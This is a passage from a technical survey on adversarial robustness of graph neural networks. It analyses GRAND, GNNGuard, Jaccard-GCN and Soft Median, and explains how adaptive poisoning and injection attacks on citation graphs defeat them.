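Feng and colleagues analyse a simplified version with two classes, two copies, no sharpening, and a single layer of weights $w$ in place of the MLP. The score of node $i$ is $\bar A_i X w$, where $\bar A_i$ is row $i$ of $\bar A$, and its probability $z_i$ is the sigmoid of that score. The loss is half the squared difference between the two copies' probabilities, summed over the nodes. Their Theorem 1 states that, in expectation,

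$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L_{\text{con}}\big] \approx \sum_i z_i^2(1-z_i)^2\,\text{Var}\big(\bar A_i \tilde X w\big).$$

The proof is short. A small change in a score changes the probability by about $z_i(1-z_i)$ times as much. The expected squared difference between two independent copies of a score is twice its variance, and the factor of one half in the loss cancels the two. For DropNode, the variance is

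$$\text{Var}\big(\bar A_i \tilde X w\big) = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j \bar A_{ij}^2\,(x_j w)^2 .$$

Each term of this sum is the square of what node $j$ contributes to the score of node $i$. Squaring penalises scores that rely on a few large contributions. For example, one neighbour that contributes 2 adds 4 to the sum, while four neighbours that contribute 0.5 each add only 1 in total. The factor $z_i^2(1-z_i)^2$ is largest when the prediction is most uncertain and vanishes when it is certain, so the penalty is heaviest for uncertain predictions that rest on a few strong neighbours. A few changed links can easily flip such predictions, so the theorem gives some reason to expect robustness.

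In the example with $K=1$, the penalty for $t$ is 0.024 on the clean graph. If the attacker adds the link to $b$ before training, the penalty rises to 0.061. The variance grows only from 0.81 to 1.06, so most of the rise in the penalty comes from the uncertainty that $b$ causes. If $b$ had the value +4, the variance would be the same but the penalty would be 0.017. The penalty therefore responds to conflict among a node's neighbours, which RGCN's variance formula does not include.

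Training can change only $w$, not $\bar A$, so it cannot weaken the link to $b$. It can still lower this penalty in several ways, but most of them do not help against an attack. It can make the prediction for $t$ more certain, but toward either class. It can also shrink all the weights. In this one-layer model, halving $w$ cuts the variance to a quarter but leaves the sign of every score unchanged, so the same attacks succeed.

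Putting less weight on words that give single papers extreme scores would help, since an attacker gains most by linking the target to such a paper. This is one way to lower the penalty, but training may lower it in other ways instead.

DropNode has a similar effect without the consistency loss. By Theorem 2 of the same paper, applying DropNode to the supervised loss adds approximately

$$\frac12\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} z_i(1-z_i)\,\text{Var}\big(\bar A_i \tilde X w\big).$$

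This is the same variance, and for each node its weight is at least twice as large as in Theorem 1. But the penalty covers only the labelled nodes, which are 140 of the 2,708 nodes in Cora. The consistency loss extends it to the rest.

### Random dropping and deliberate attacks

Dropping nodes at random is a weak imitation of an attack. If a node has ten neighbours and an attacker would cut off five particular ones, a random copy made with a drop rate of 0.5 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of hiding only those five. Training minimises the average loss over the copies, so such a rare case has little influence on the weights.

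DropNode also only removes information. The network never trains on a copy in which a theory paper has gained a link to a neural-network paper, yet most attacks mainly add links. Mujkanovic and colleagues found this pattern in their adaptive attacks on every defence they examined, including GRAND.

GRAND drops node features at random only during training. At inference, it uses the features of every node, so a hostile neighbour always contributes in full, and the model under attack is a fixed, smooth function of the links.

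An evasion attack adds links after training, so the training loss does not include them. The variance penalty limits how much a node depends on the neighbours it had during training. Any protection against neighbours added later has to come indirectly, through which words the model learns to give weight to.

Under a poisoning attack, the hostile links are present in training and the consistency loss covers them, but the guessed labels can make the error worse. With $K=8$, the poisoned score of $t$ in the example is −0.62, which gives the wrong class a probability of 0.65. Sharpening at $T=0.5$ raises this to 0.78, and the consistency loss then pulls the predictions for the copies towards the wrong class. If $t$ has no label, the supervised loss does not correct this directly.

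### Accuracy and ablations

GRAND's gains in accuracy on clean graphs are well supported. Feng and colleagues averaged its results over 100 runs and took the other methods' results from the original papers. On Cora, GRAND reached 85.4%, compared with 81.5% for a GCN. It also beat GCN and GAT on six other graphs, the largest with 593,486 nodes. Its advantage was greater when labels were scarce. With 1% of Cora labelled, GRAND reached 69.1%, compared with 62.8% for the GCN.

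They also removed parts of the method to see what each one adds. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the clean graphs.

| Version | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| Averaged propagation and MLP only | 83.2 | 70.3 | 78.5 |
| The same with DropNode, no consistency loss | 84.4 | 73.1 | 80.9 |
| GRAND without sharpening | 84.6 | 72.2 | 81.6 |
| GRAND with one copy per step | 84.7 | 74.8 | 81.0 |
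| GRAND in full | 85.4 | 75.4 | 82.7 |

Of the 3.9 points GRAND gains over the GCN on Cora, 1.7 come from the averaged propagation, 1.2 from DropNode and 1.0 from the consistency loss. On the other two graphs, the propagation adds nothing, and DropNode contributes slightly more than the consistency loss.

With only one copy, there is no second prediction to compare, so the consistency loss rewards only confidence. This version is still 1.7 points more accurate on Citeseer than the version without that loss. Without sharpening, the loss rewards only agreement, and accuracy on Citeseer is 0.9 points lower than with no consistency loss. At least on Citeseer, the benefit seems to come mostly from rewarding confidence, and rewarding agreement between copies seems to help only when confidence is rewarded too.

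The choice of what to drop matters less. GRAND reached 84.9% on Cora with ordinary dropout in place of DropNode, and 84.5% with DropEdge. Replacing the MLP with a GCN or a GAT also lowered accuracy, which Feng and colleagues attribute to over-smoothing.

### The robustness test

The evidence for GRAND's robustness is much more limited, because Feng and colleagues tested it only on Cora. They compared GRAND with GCN and GAT under random link additions and Metattack. After they added 10% random links, accuracy fell by 7% for GRAND, 12% for GCN and 37% for GAT. GRAND was also more accurate than both at every level of Metattack, and its lead grew with the number of changes.

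A fall of 7% leaves GRAND at roughly 78% or 79%, far above the MLP's 55.1%, so the links were still useful. However, adding random links is the mildest attack in common use. Metattack is stronger, but here it was transferred from a GCN-like surrogate, and GRAND's different architecture alone may have weakened it.

The tuning also favoured GRAND. Feng and colleagues noticed that its accuracy under Metattack was sensitive to $K$, and they searched for the best value from 5 to 8 separately for each level of attack. They used the same settings for GCN and GAT at every level. A defender could reasonably tune $K$ on a poisoned graph with labelled validation nodes, but then the other networks should have been tuned too. Part of GRAND's lead under Metattack may therefore come from tuning.

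GRAND kept its advantage over GCN and GAT even without the consistency loss, which weakens the explanation that agreement between copies makes the network robust. One alternative, from Theorem 2, is that DropNode penalises the same variance through the supervised loss alone. Another is that the propagation preserves some of each node's own features, which does not depend on randomness. The worked example with $K=1$ resisted the attack for this second reason alone, without any training.

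Separating these explanations would require attacking the version with neither DropNode nor the consistency loss. Feng and colleagues measured its accuracy on clean graphs but did not include it in the robustness test. If it did as well as GRAND under attack, the robustness would come from the averaged propagation, and the random copies would improve only accuracy.

### Building an attack against GRAND

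Evasion attacks on GRAND need no special adaptation, because the trained network is an MLP applied to $\bar A X$ and gradients pass through both parts to the links. The adaptations that Mujkanovic and colleagues describe all concern poisoning, where the attacker has to differentiate through all of training. For GRAND, this takes a lot of compute, because every training step involves several random copies and several rounds of propagation. The gradients are also noisy, because the random draws differ each time the attacker retrains the network.

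They dealt with these obstacles as follows:

- They reduced the number of copies per training step to one and wrote their own gradient calculation for the propagation, both to save memory.
- They used the same random seed in every iteration of Metattack and Meta-PGD. The attacker then compares two altered graphs under the same random draws, and a difference in the loss reflects the links and not chance.
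- They started Meta-PGD from a set of changes that the same attack had found on ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaned version of the graph together with the network's weights. Otherwise the search stalled, presumably in a local optimum.

They were surprised that changes found on a GCN were not a good enough starting point for the attack. This also matters for the original robustness test, because a defender who had tried only attacks built around a GCN would have overestimated GRAND's robustness. They compared variants of the attack and confirmed that it was weaker without the starting point from ProGNN and with a limit on the number of training steps it differentiated through.

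As with RGCN, they measured the damage on the unmodified defence. With a single copy, the attacker's version of GRAND has no agreement term, only the reward for confidence. The links the attacker found still harmed the full network, so the attacker evidently did not need to model the agreement between copies. The GRAND experiments took several days of GPU time, whereas most of the others took a few hours.

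Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned GRAND before attacking it because the default settings gave poor accuracy on clean graphs. They also describe all the models in their study as using two propagation steps, whereas Feng and colleagues had used eight on Cora. Judging by the worked example, fewer steps should make GRAND harder to attack.

The added links that succeeded against GRAND joined papers at least as dissimilar as those in attacks on a GCN. This is unsurprising, since GRAND does not filter out links between dissimilar papers. Most of the changes were still additions, but deleting links was disproportionately useful against GRAND. This fits poorly with the idea behind DropNode, which trains the network to cope with missing neighbours.

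GRAND still kept some of its advantage over a GCN in some settings. Ngo and colleagues ranked it second among the defences on the citation graphs when the attacks were not aimed at it.

### GRAND+

GRAND repeats its propagation over the whole graph for every copy in every training step, which is too slow for large graphs. Feng, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *GRAND+*, replaced this with a calculation that they carry out once, before training. The new propagation matrix is

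$$\Pi = \sum_{n=0}^{N} w_n P^n, \qquad P = \tilde D^{-1}\tilde A,$$

where the non-negative weights $w_n$ sum to 1 and set the importance of each distance. Row $s$ of $P^n$ gives the probabilities of where a random walk from node $s$ ends after $n$ steps.

To approximate a row, the algorithm places a probability of 1 on node $s$ and repeatedly divides each node's share equally among its neighbours. It skips any node whose share is below a threshold proportional to its degree. GRAND+ then keeps only the $k$ largest entries of the row, with $k$ from 16 to 64 in the settings that Feng and colleagues chose. Training can then use small batches of nodes, with DropNode applied to the remaining entries.

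GRAND+ also changes the consistency loss to keep unreliable predictions out of training. The loss includes an unlabelled node only if the largest probability in the node's averaged prediction reaches a threshold $\gamma$, which Feng and colleagues set to 2 divided by the number of classes. PubMed has three classes, so its threshold is about 0.67. A node with an averaged prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) would be included, but one with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would not.

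The best version of GRAND+ reached 85.0% on PubMed, compared with 82.7% for GRAND. The gains were smaller on Cora (0.4 points) and Citeseer (0.2 points). On the graph with 593,486 nodes, GRAND+ took 10 to 17 seconds, while GRAND took 750. GRAND+ also ran on a citation graph of more than ten million papers, where GRAND ran out of memory.

Feng and colleagues tested GRAND+ for accuracy and speed but not under attack, and its robustness can't be inferred from GRAND's. By Theorem 1, the consistency loss acts most strongly on nodes whose class the network is unsure of, and the new threshold excludes these nodes. A poisoning attack would therefore remove a node from the consistency loss if it made the network unsure about that node, but not if it made the network confidently wrong. Keeping only the largest matrix entries doesn't filter out an attacker's links either, because a link added to a paper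 with few neighbours has a large entry, and GRAND+ goes back to the full matrix at inference.

### Consistency losses since 2025

Later work helps to explain why random dropping yields only limited robustness. Lee, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Buffer*, studied DropEdge and split its training objective into two parts. One measures how well the network predicts the true classes on the full graph, and they call it the bias. The other is a robustness term that measures how much the predictions change when links are missing:

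$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q(y_i\mid G_i)\,\big\|\,Q(y_i\mid \tilde G_i)\big).$$

Here $Q$ is the network's prediction, $G_i$ the neighbourhood of node $i$, and $\tilde G_i$ the same neighbourhood after random deletions. DropEdge applies this consistency loss implicitly. In a GCN trained on PubMed, DropEdge reduced the robustness term, but the bias rose by about as much and test accuracy hardly changed. The same happened on all the datasets tested.

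They trace the problem to the aggregation step. In an MLP, the difference between two outputs is at most a constant times the difference between the inputs, and training can make this constant smaller. In a GCN, every layer adds a further difference from the links, even when the features entering the layer are identical.

GRAND aggregates only before the MLP, so changed links affect its output only through the change they make to $\bar A X$. The MLP can learn to dampen this change, which may be one reason random dropping works better in GRAND than in a GCN. But training cannot reduce the change itself, which depends only on the graph and the features.

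Lee and colleagues' remedy adds a small block of weights to each layer of a network already trained in the usual way. The block adds $(D+I)^{-1}H\,W$ to the result of the aggregation, where $D$ holds the node degrees and $H$ the node's representations from all earlier layers. Because its output depends on the node's degree, the block can compensate when the node loses links. They freeze the original weights and train only the block, with one loss term that keeps its predictions close to those of the original network and another that penalises changes under DropEdge. This improved accuracy across 12 datasets. The training loss covers only links removed at random, so, like DropNode, it does not cover links that an attacker adds.

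Other recent methods train the network against different kinds of perturbation. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) perturbs the hidden representations in every layer, whereas earlier methods perturbed the features, the weights or the links. *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (2026) uses a consistency loss between a clean graph and an attacked one, which gave a better balance between accuracy and robustness in tests on molecules.

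## GNNGuard: filtering edges by similarity

GRAND drops features at random, whether or not an attacker has touched the graph. Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard instead try to remove the attacker's links. Both compare the two nodes at the ends of each link, because researchers noticed that early attacks tended to connect dissimilar nodes.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, examined the changes that several attacks made to fool a GCN. The attacks added more links than they removed, mostly joining the target to nodes with different features and a different class. In one example from Cora-ML, the target was a paper with three neighbours. Nettack removed its link to a paper with similar words and added links to two papers that shared no words with it.

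Wu and colleagues then let a GCN learn a weight for every link. After a Nettack attack on one node, an ordinary GCN misclassified that node with a confidence of 0.998, while the GCN with learned weights classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Most links between dissimilar papers had received low weights. Although the test covered only one node, it suggested that deleting such links before training might also work.

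### Jaccard-GCN

The resulting defence usually goes by the name Jaccard-GCN. For two papers $u$ and $v$, it computes the Jaccard similarity

$$J_{uv} = \frac{\text{number of words in both papers}}{\text{number of words in at least one of them}},$$

deletes every link with a similarity of zero, and trains an ordinary GCN on the rest. A defender can also set a higher threshold. The filter takes a single pass over the links, and it hardly affected accuracy on clean graphs: 80.7% with the filter and 80.9% without it on Cora-ML, and 69.6% and 69.5% on Citeseer.

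Wu and colleagues attacked 40 nodes with four methods, including Nettack, and retrained the network after each attack. The GCN classified at most 5% of the targets correctly without the filter, compared with 60% to 78% on Cora-ML and 78% to 83% on Citeseer with it. They concluded that the defence does not depend on the attack, but none of the four methods took the filter into account.

### How GNNGuard weights the links

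*GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) moved the comparison inside the network. Before every layer, it compares linked nodes by their current hidden states and gives the remaining links different weights. It can be added to many kinds of graph network.

The released code differs from the paper. Mujkanovic and colleagues followed the code, which computes the weights for a layer as follows:

1. **Similarity and cut-off.** For each link, it computes the cosine similarity of the two hidden states, $c_{ij} = h_i\cdot h_j / (\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert)$. The link gets the weight $s_{ij} = c_{ij}$ if this is at least 0.1, and zero otherwise.
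2. **Rescaling.** It divides each weight by the node's total, $\gamma_{ij} = s_{ij}/\sum_k s_{ik}$, so the weights of a node's neighbours sum to 1.
3. **Self-loops.** It gives the node itself the weight $\gamma_{ii} = 1/(1+d_i)$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours that passed the cut-off. It then replaces every non-zero weight by its exponential, $\hat\gamma_{ij} = e^{\gamma_{ij}}$.
4. **Memory.** It mixes the result with the weights from the previous layer, $\Omega^{(l)} = \beta\,\Omega^{(l-1)} + (1-\beta)\,\hat\Gamma^{(l)}$, where training sets $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

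An ordinary GCN layer then uses $\Omega^{(l)}$, with the usual degree normalisation, in place of the adjacency matrix.

The exponential makes the cut-off more important than the weighting. After rescaling, every weight lies between 0 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1 and $e \approx 2.72$. A neighbour that barely passes the cut-off therefore gets more than a third of the weight of the most similar one. In the paper, there is no exponential, and the neighbours' weights are proportional to their similarity.

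The paper also prunes with a learned rule rather than a fixed cut-off at 0.1. It computes a score $\sigma(w_1\alpha_{ij} + w_2\alpha_{ji})$ from the rescaled weights $\alpha$ in both directions, with learned $w_1$ and $w_2$, and cuts the link if the score is below 0.5. The released code leaves this step switched off. As printed, the rule could hardly work as a similarity filter. If $\sigma$ is the usual logistic function, the score is below 0.5 exactly when $w_1\alpha_{ij} + w_2\alpha_{ji}$ is negative. When all similarities are positive, the rule cuts nothing if $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both positive and everything if both are negative. If they have opposite signs, the decision depends on the ratio of $\alpha_{ij}$ to $\alpha_{ji}$ rather than on how similar the nodes are. The hard threshold also has a gradient of zero, so ordinary training could not adjust $w_1$ and $w_2$.

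Zhang and Zitnik added the memory to keep training stable when a layer suddenly loses many links. The memory also makes the filter less strict, because a link that passes in the first layer keeps part of its weight in the second even if it fails there.

### A link that fails and a link that passes

In the earlier example, the target paper $t$ has the value 1, its neighbour $a$ has 2, and the attacker adds a link to $b$, a neural-network paper with the value −4. Suppose every paper contains 20 words, so the cosine similarity of two papers is the number of words they share divided by 20. $t$ and $a$ share eight words, so their similarity is 0.4, while $t$ and $b$ share one, so theirs is 0.05.

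GNNGuard cuts the link to $b$, so only $t$ and $a$ remain in the sum, with weights of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ and $e^{1} \approx 2.72$, or 0.38 and 0.62 after normalisation. The result is $0.38 + 2\times 0.62 = 1.62$, the same as before the attack, whereas the GCN's result fell to −0.18. Jaccard-GCN would have kept the link, because a single shared word is enough to pass a threshold of zero.

An attacker who knows the filter looks for a different paper. Let $c$ be another neural-network paper with the value −4 that shares six words with $t$. It has one other neighbour, with which it shares eight words. The similarity of $t$ and $c$ is 0.3, so the link passes. After normalisation, the weights of $t$, $a$ and $c$ are 0.30, 0.39 and 0.33, and the result is

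$$0.30 + 2\times 0.39 - 4\times 0.33 \approx -0.23.$$

The prediction flips, and the result is slightly worse than the GCN's. If $c$ shared only two words with $t$, the link would still pass, but the result would be +0.25. The filter therefore makes the attacker's search harder, because the paper must come from another class and also be fairly similar to the target.

### The original experiments

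Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard on five kinds of graph network and four graphs: Cora, Citeseer, a part of the ogbn-arxiv citation graph with 31,971 papers, and DP, a network of human proteins in which the task is to predict related diseases. They used only poisoning attacks:

- Nettack on the target's own links, with a budget equal to the target's degree.
- Nettack on the links of five of the target's neighbours.
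- Metattack, with a budget of 20% of all links.

The table shows the accuracy of a GCN in per cent with each defence, under direct Nettack attacks and under Metattack.

| Attack and graph | No defence | Jaccard-GCN | RGCN | SVD-GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, Cora | 25.0 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
| Nettack, Citeseer | 17.5 | 43.5 | 23.0 | 61.5 | 72.0 |
| Nettack, ogbn-arxiv | 23.5 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 37.0 | 42.5 |
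| Nettack, DP | 21.5 | 34.0 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| Metattack, Cora | 57.8 | 68.4 | 57.1 | 67.8 | 71.4 |
| Metattack, Citeseer | 60.1 | 64.6 | 58.3 | 66.8 | 68.1 |
| Metattack, ogbn-arxiv | 41.0 | 40.9 | 43.6 | 41.3 | 44.4 |
| Metattack, DP | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.8 | 49.3 | 53.9 |

GNNGuard was the most accurate in every row, but its lead over Jaccard-GCN was 9 to 29 percentage points under Nettack and only about 3 under Metattack. On clean graphs, GNNGuard changed accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction.

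Zhang and Zitnik wrote that GNNGuard restored accuracy to about its level without an attack. For the Nettack results, they compared GNNGuard's accuracy on the attacked nodes with the clean accuracy over the whole test set, which was 82.6% on Cora. But they chose 40 target nodes that were classified correctly before the attack, so the right baseline is close to 100%. Under attack, GNNGuard still misclassified about 30% of the targets on Cora and more than half on ogbn-arxiv. The mismatched baseline also explains why GNNGuard sometimes seemed to do better under attack than a network on the clean graph, as in one test on Citeseer where it scored 86.5% against 72.4%.

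The GNNGuard paper also reports tests on ogbn-arxiv with parts of the defence switched off. Most of the protection came from pruning links. Removing that step lowered accuracy under Nettack by 7 to 21 points, depending on the network, while removing the memory lowered it by 1 to 5 points.

Another test on Cora varied how many links Metattack could change. When the limit rose from 20% to 25% of the links, the undefended GCN's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 53.1%, while GNNGuard's rose slightly from 71.4% to 72.9%. The extra changes evidently did little against GNNGuard, which is unsurprising because the attack was not designed for it.

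In the published reviews of *GNNGuard* (NeurIPS, 2020), one reviewer raised this problem and asked for an attack tailored to the defence. The reviewer suggested adding a term to Metattack's loss that favours links between nodes with similar representations. The published experiments contain no such attack.

### Attacks that take the filter into account

Mujkanovic and colleagues built these attacks later. They needed about half an hour to produce a first version that broke Jaccard-GCN. Its filter depends only on the papers' words, which a link attack cannot change, so a pair of papers that fails the filter once will always fail it. Gradient attacks need no adaptation, because the gradient for such a pair is zero and the attack skips it. For Nettack, they restricted the search to links that pass the filter.

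They also used a greedy brute-force attack on single nodes, which can be used against any defence. At each step, it tries every possible change to the links of the target and its neighbours, runs the defended network on each, and keeps the most damaging one. It stops when the prediction flips or the budget runs out.

GNNGuard takes more care to attack because its later layers compare hidden states, which change with the graph. A pair that fails the cut-off now may pass after the attacker has added other links, but if the gradient for this pair is zero, the attacker cannot tell this from the gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore kept the cut-off from suppressing these gradients. The released code also blocks gradients through the first three steps during training, and an attacker has to restore them because the links enter the network at those steps.

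The rescaling caused a numerical problem. The code divides by a node's total similarity $s$, or by 1 if $s$ is below a small constant $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent works with fractional links, so $s$ can be tiny, and the derivative of $1/s$ grows as $1/s^2$. With the original $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the derivative can reach $10^{12}$. As with RGCN, the attack used a larger constant, $10^{-2}$, which limits the derivative to $10^4$.

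The successful attacks on GNNGuard joined nodes with very similar features. They also deleted links more often than attacks on most other defences did, though most changes were still additions. A filter cannot restore a deleted link, and the rescaling makes deletions still more useful to the attacker because it gives a node's remaining neighbours the same total weight however dissimilar they are. In the example, adding a paper $c$ that shares only two words with $t$ left the result at +0.25. If the attacker also deletes the link to $a$, $c$ is the only neighbour left and gets the full weight, so the result drops to −1.99.

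To get past Jaccard-GCN's filter, attackers only had to avoid pairs of nodes with no shared words. The links they changed joined nodes of the same class about as often as links changed in attacks on an undefended GCN, so the filter did not force them to give up the harmful links between classes. Under adaptive attacks, neither Jaccard-GCN nor GNNGuard kept a meaningful advantage over an undefended GCN.

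Mujkanovic and colleagues found the same on a much larger graph. They built a cosine version of Jaccard-GCN for the full ogbn-arxiv graph of about 170,000 papers and attacked it with PR-BCD. The filter gave some protection against an attack computed on a GCN, but it did slightly worse than the GCN under the adaptive attack.

### Attackers who add nodes

In many real networks, an attacker cannot change existing links but can create new accounts or documents. In such an injection attack, the attacker chooses both the features of the new nodes and their links. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) showed that this freedom makes the attack stronger against an undefended model but easier to filter, because optimising a new node's features makes them less and less similar to the target's.

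To get around this, they added a reward for similarity to the attacker's objective:

$$\max\;\; \ell_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{new}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{new}}} \cos\Big(x_u,\; \sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_u d_j}}\Big).$$

$V_{\text{new}}$ is the set of added nodes, $N(u)$ is the set of neighbours of $u$, and $\lambda$ sets how much similarity matters. This is close to what the NeurIPS reviewer had suggested for Metattack.

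Chen and colleagues tested five injection attacks, with and without this term, against GNNGuard and related filters. They computed the attacks on a GCN, without access to the defended networks. On Cora, the best filter for each attack kept 83% to 84% accuracy without the term, but only 42% to 57% with it. An MLP, which ignores the links, did better, at 61.8%. The effect was smaller on Citeseer, where accuracy fell from about 75% to between 61% and 70%, and the MLP reached 65.6%. An attacker who knows that a defence filters edges by similarity can therefore defeat it without knowing its weights.

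The extra term makes the attack somewhat weaker against undefended networks. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) proposes an attack meant to avoid this trade-off. It needs no surrogate model and preserves similarity implicitly. In *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (2023), another injection attack usually left GNNGuard and a faster variant with lower accuracy than a plain GCN.

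The faster variant comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that the computation in GNNGuard's released code grows with the square of the number of nodes. In the GNNGuard paper, it grows only linearly with the number of links.

### When linked nodes differ

On a heterophilous graph, genuine links often join dissimilar nodes, so a similarity filter can remove links the network needs. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, this was the reviewers' main concern. In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard was the best defence on the citation graphs, but it removed every link from Chameleon.

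To address this, Zhang and Zitnik compared the structure around nodes instead of their features. They counted the small patterns around each node, such as triangles and stars, and collected the counts in a vector of 73 numbers. GNNGuard then used the cosine similarity of these vectors, so it treated two nodes as similar if they had the same structural role, even if they were far apart or had different features.

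The GNNGuard paper tested the defence on artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes, made of cycles with small house-shaped attachments, where each node's class was its structural role. A direct Nettack attack reduced a GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 38.5%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 71.5% with GNNGuard and 52.5% with RGCN.

This shows that the method can work with another measure of similarity, but the defender has to know which one suits the graph. In this test, the classes were defined by the same kind of structure that the vectors measure. The vectors also depend on the links, so an attacker can alter the similarity scores by changing links, which isn't possible when the filter compares the words in papers.

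### Successors in 2025

Later methods keep filtering but try to fix some of its weaknesses. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, found that when Metattack adds 25% more links, Jaccard-GCN protects nodes with few links less well than other nodes. These nodes get little information from neighbours even without an attack, and most nodes in citation graphs have few links.

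De2GNN removes links between dissimilar nodes throughout the graph and adds links to similar nodes where a node has few neighbours. It also builds a second graph that joins each node to those with the most similar features. It runs a separate network on each graph and combines their results using a learned attention weight for each node. The second graph does not use the original links, so a link attack cannot alter it. An attacker can still alter the first graph by adding links between similar nodes of different classes.

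*Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (Wang, 2025) scores links by their effect on a trained network instead of by the similarity of the original features. The method trains a network on the given graph, takes each node's representation from the last hidden layer, and joins nodes with similar representations in a new graph. It compares the two graphs to score how much each original link weakens robustness, then removes the links with the worst scores before the final training. This could catch a harmful link between two papers with similar words, which GNNGuard's first layer would let through. Under a poisoning attack, however, the first network also trains on the attacker's links, which may corrupt the representations used for scoring.

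## Soft Median: replacing the average over neighbours

Soft Median replaces the GCN's average over the neighbours with a kind of median, so that a neighbour far from the rest counts for very little. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how to estimate the centre of a set of numbers when some of them are corrupt. Soft Median compares the neighbours with one another and has no similarity threshold, whereas GNNGuard compares each neighbour with the target node and cuts the links that look wrong.

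### The breakdown point

Suppose a node receives the values 1, 1.2 and 0.9 from its genuine neighbours, and an attacker adds a fourth neighbour with the value −5. The average falls from 1.03 to −0.475. If the hostile value were −50, the average would fall to −11.7, so a single neighbour can move the average further by sending a more extreme value. The median of the four values is 0.95, halfway between the two middle ones, whether the hostile value is −5 or −50.

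The median fails once an attacker controls half the values. If the attacker adds three neighbours with the value −5, the two middle values are −5 and 0.9, and the median drops to −2.05. If the added neighbours had the value −50 instead, the median would drop to −24.55.

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the inputs that someone has to corrupt to move the result arbitrarily far. For $n$ inputs, it is $1/n$ for the average and $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, or about one half, for the median. No estimator that shifts and rotates along with the data can have a higher breakdown point than the median.

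A real attacker can only link to nodes that exist, which limits the hostile values, but they can still do a lot of damage. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) gives an example in which Nettack added links to one node until they made up about 25% of its inputs, which pushed the average outside the region that the genuine neighbours span.

### The Soft Medoid

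Each node's hidden state is a vector, and vectors have no natural order, so they have no obvious median. One substitute is the medoid, the input vector with the smallest total distance to the others. A network that used the medoid directly would pass on one neighbour's vector and discard the rest, so gradients would flow only through that neighbour during training.

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann therefore proposed the Soft Medoid, a weighted average in which central inputs get large weights:

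$$\sum_i s_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_i\rVert\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_q\rVert\right)} .$$

The temperature $T$ sets how steeply the weights fall with distance. As $T$ approaches 0, the formula gives the medoid, and as $T$ grows, it approaches the plain average. For the values 1, 1.2, 0.9 and −5, the total distances to the other values are 6.3, 6.7, 6.3 and 18.1. At $T=1$, the hostile neighbour (−5) gets a weight of about three in a million, and the result is 1.01.

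The Soft Medoid has a breakdown point of one half at every finite temperature. If $n_c$ genuine inputs lie at zero and $n_h$ hostile ones lie together at a distance $p$, the weight of a hostile input relative to a genuine one is $\exp(-(n_c-n_h)\,p/T)$. When genuine inputs are in the majority, this weight shrinks exponentially as $p$ increases, while the distance grows only linearly, so the hostile contribution vanishes.

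Geisler and colleagues judged the method mainly by certificates. They used randomised smoothing, which takes a vote among a network's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the graph and gives a probabilistic guarantee for the result. The table shows their results on Cora-ML. The certificate score adds up the shares of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified, over many combinations of added and deleted links. All versions except the first spread the links by PageRank, as explained below.

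| Aggregation | Accuracy (%) | Certificate score | Added links certified per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.3 | 1.84 | 0.25 |
| GCN with PageRank | 83.5 | 1.98 | 0.25 |
| Median of each feature | 80.1 | 2.38 | 0.41 |
| Medoid | 72.4 | 4.05 | 0.73 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=1$ | 82.3 | 4.31 | 0.66 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=0.5$ | 79.5 | 5.07 | 0.79 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=0.2$ | 77.0 | 5.60 | 0.89 |

At $T=1$ the Soft Medoid more than doubled the GCN's certificate score without losing accuracy. RGCN and Jaccard-GCN scored 1.46 and 0.86, both below the undefended GCN. The guarantees are still weak, because even the most robust version certifies correctly classified nodes against fewer than one added link on average. The certificates also apply to the vote, not to the network on its own.

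The 2020 paper includes attacks on the network itself, but only transfer attacks. It also reports that the versions that were more robust to changed links were less robust to changed features.

### From Soft Medoid to Soft Median

The Soft Medoid needs the distance between every pair of neighbours, so its cost grows with the square of their number. A year later, Geisler and colleagues replaced it with the Soft Median, which needs only one distance per neighbour. It first takes the median of each hidden feature separately, which gives a vector $\bar x$, and then weights each neighbour by its distance to that vector:

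$$s_v = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert \bar x - x_v\rVert/(T\sqrt d)\right)}{\sum_u \exp\left(-\lVert \bar x - x_u\rVert/(T\sqrt d)\right)} .$$

Here $d$ is the number of hidden features. In the example $d=1$ and $\bar x = 0.95$, so the distances of 1, 1.2, 0.9 and −5 are 0.05, 0.25, 0.05 and 5.95. At $T=1$ the weights are 0.354, 0.290, 0.354 and 0.001, and the result is

$$0.354\times 1 + 0.290\times 1.2 + 0.354\times 0.9 - 0.001\times 5 \approx 1.02 .$$

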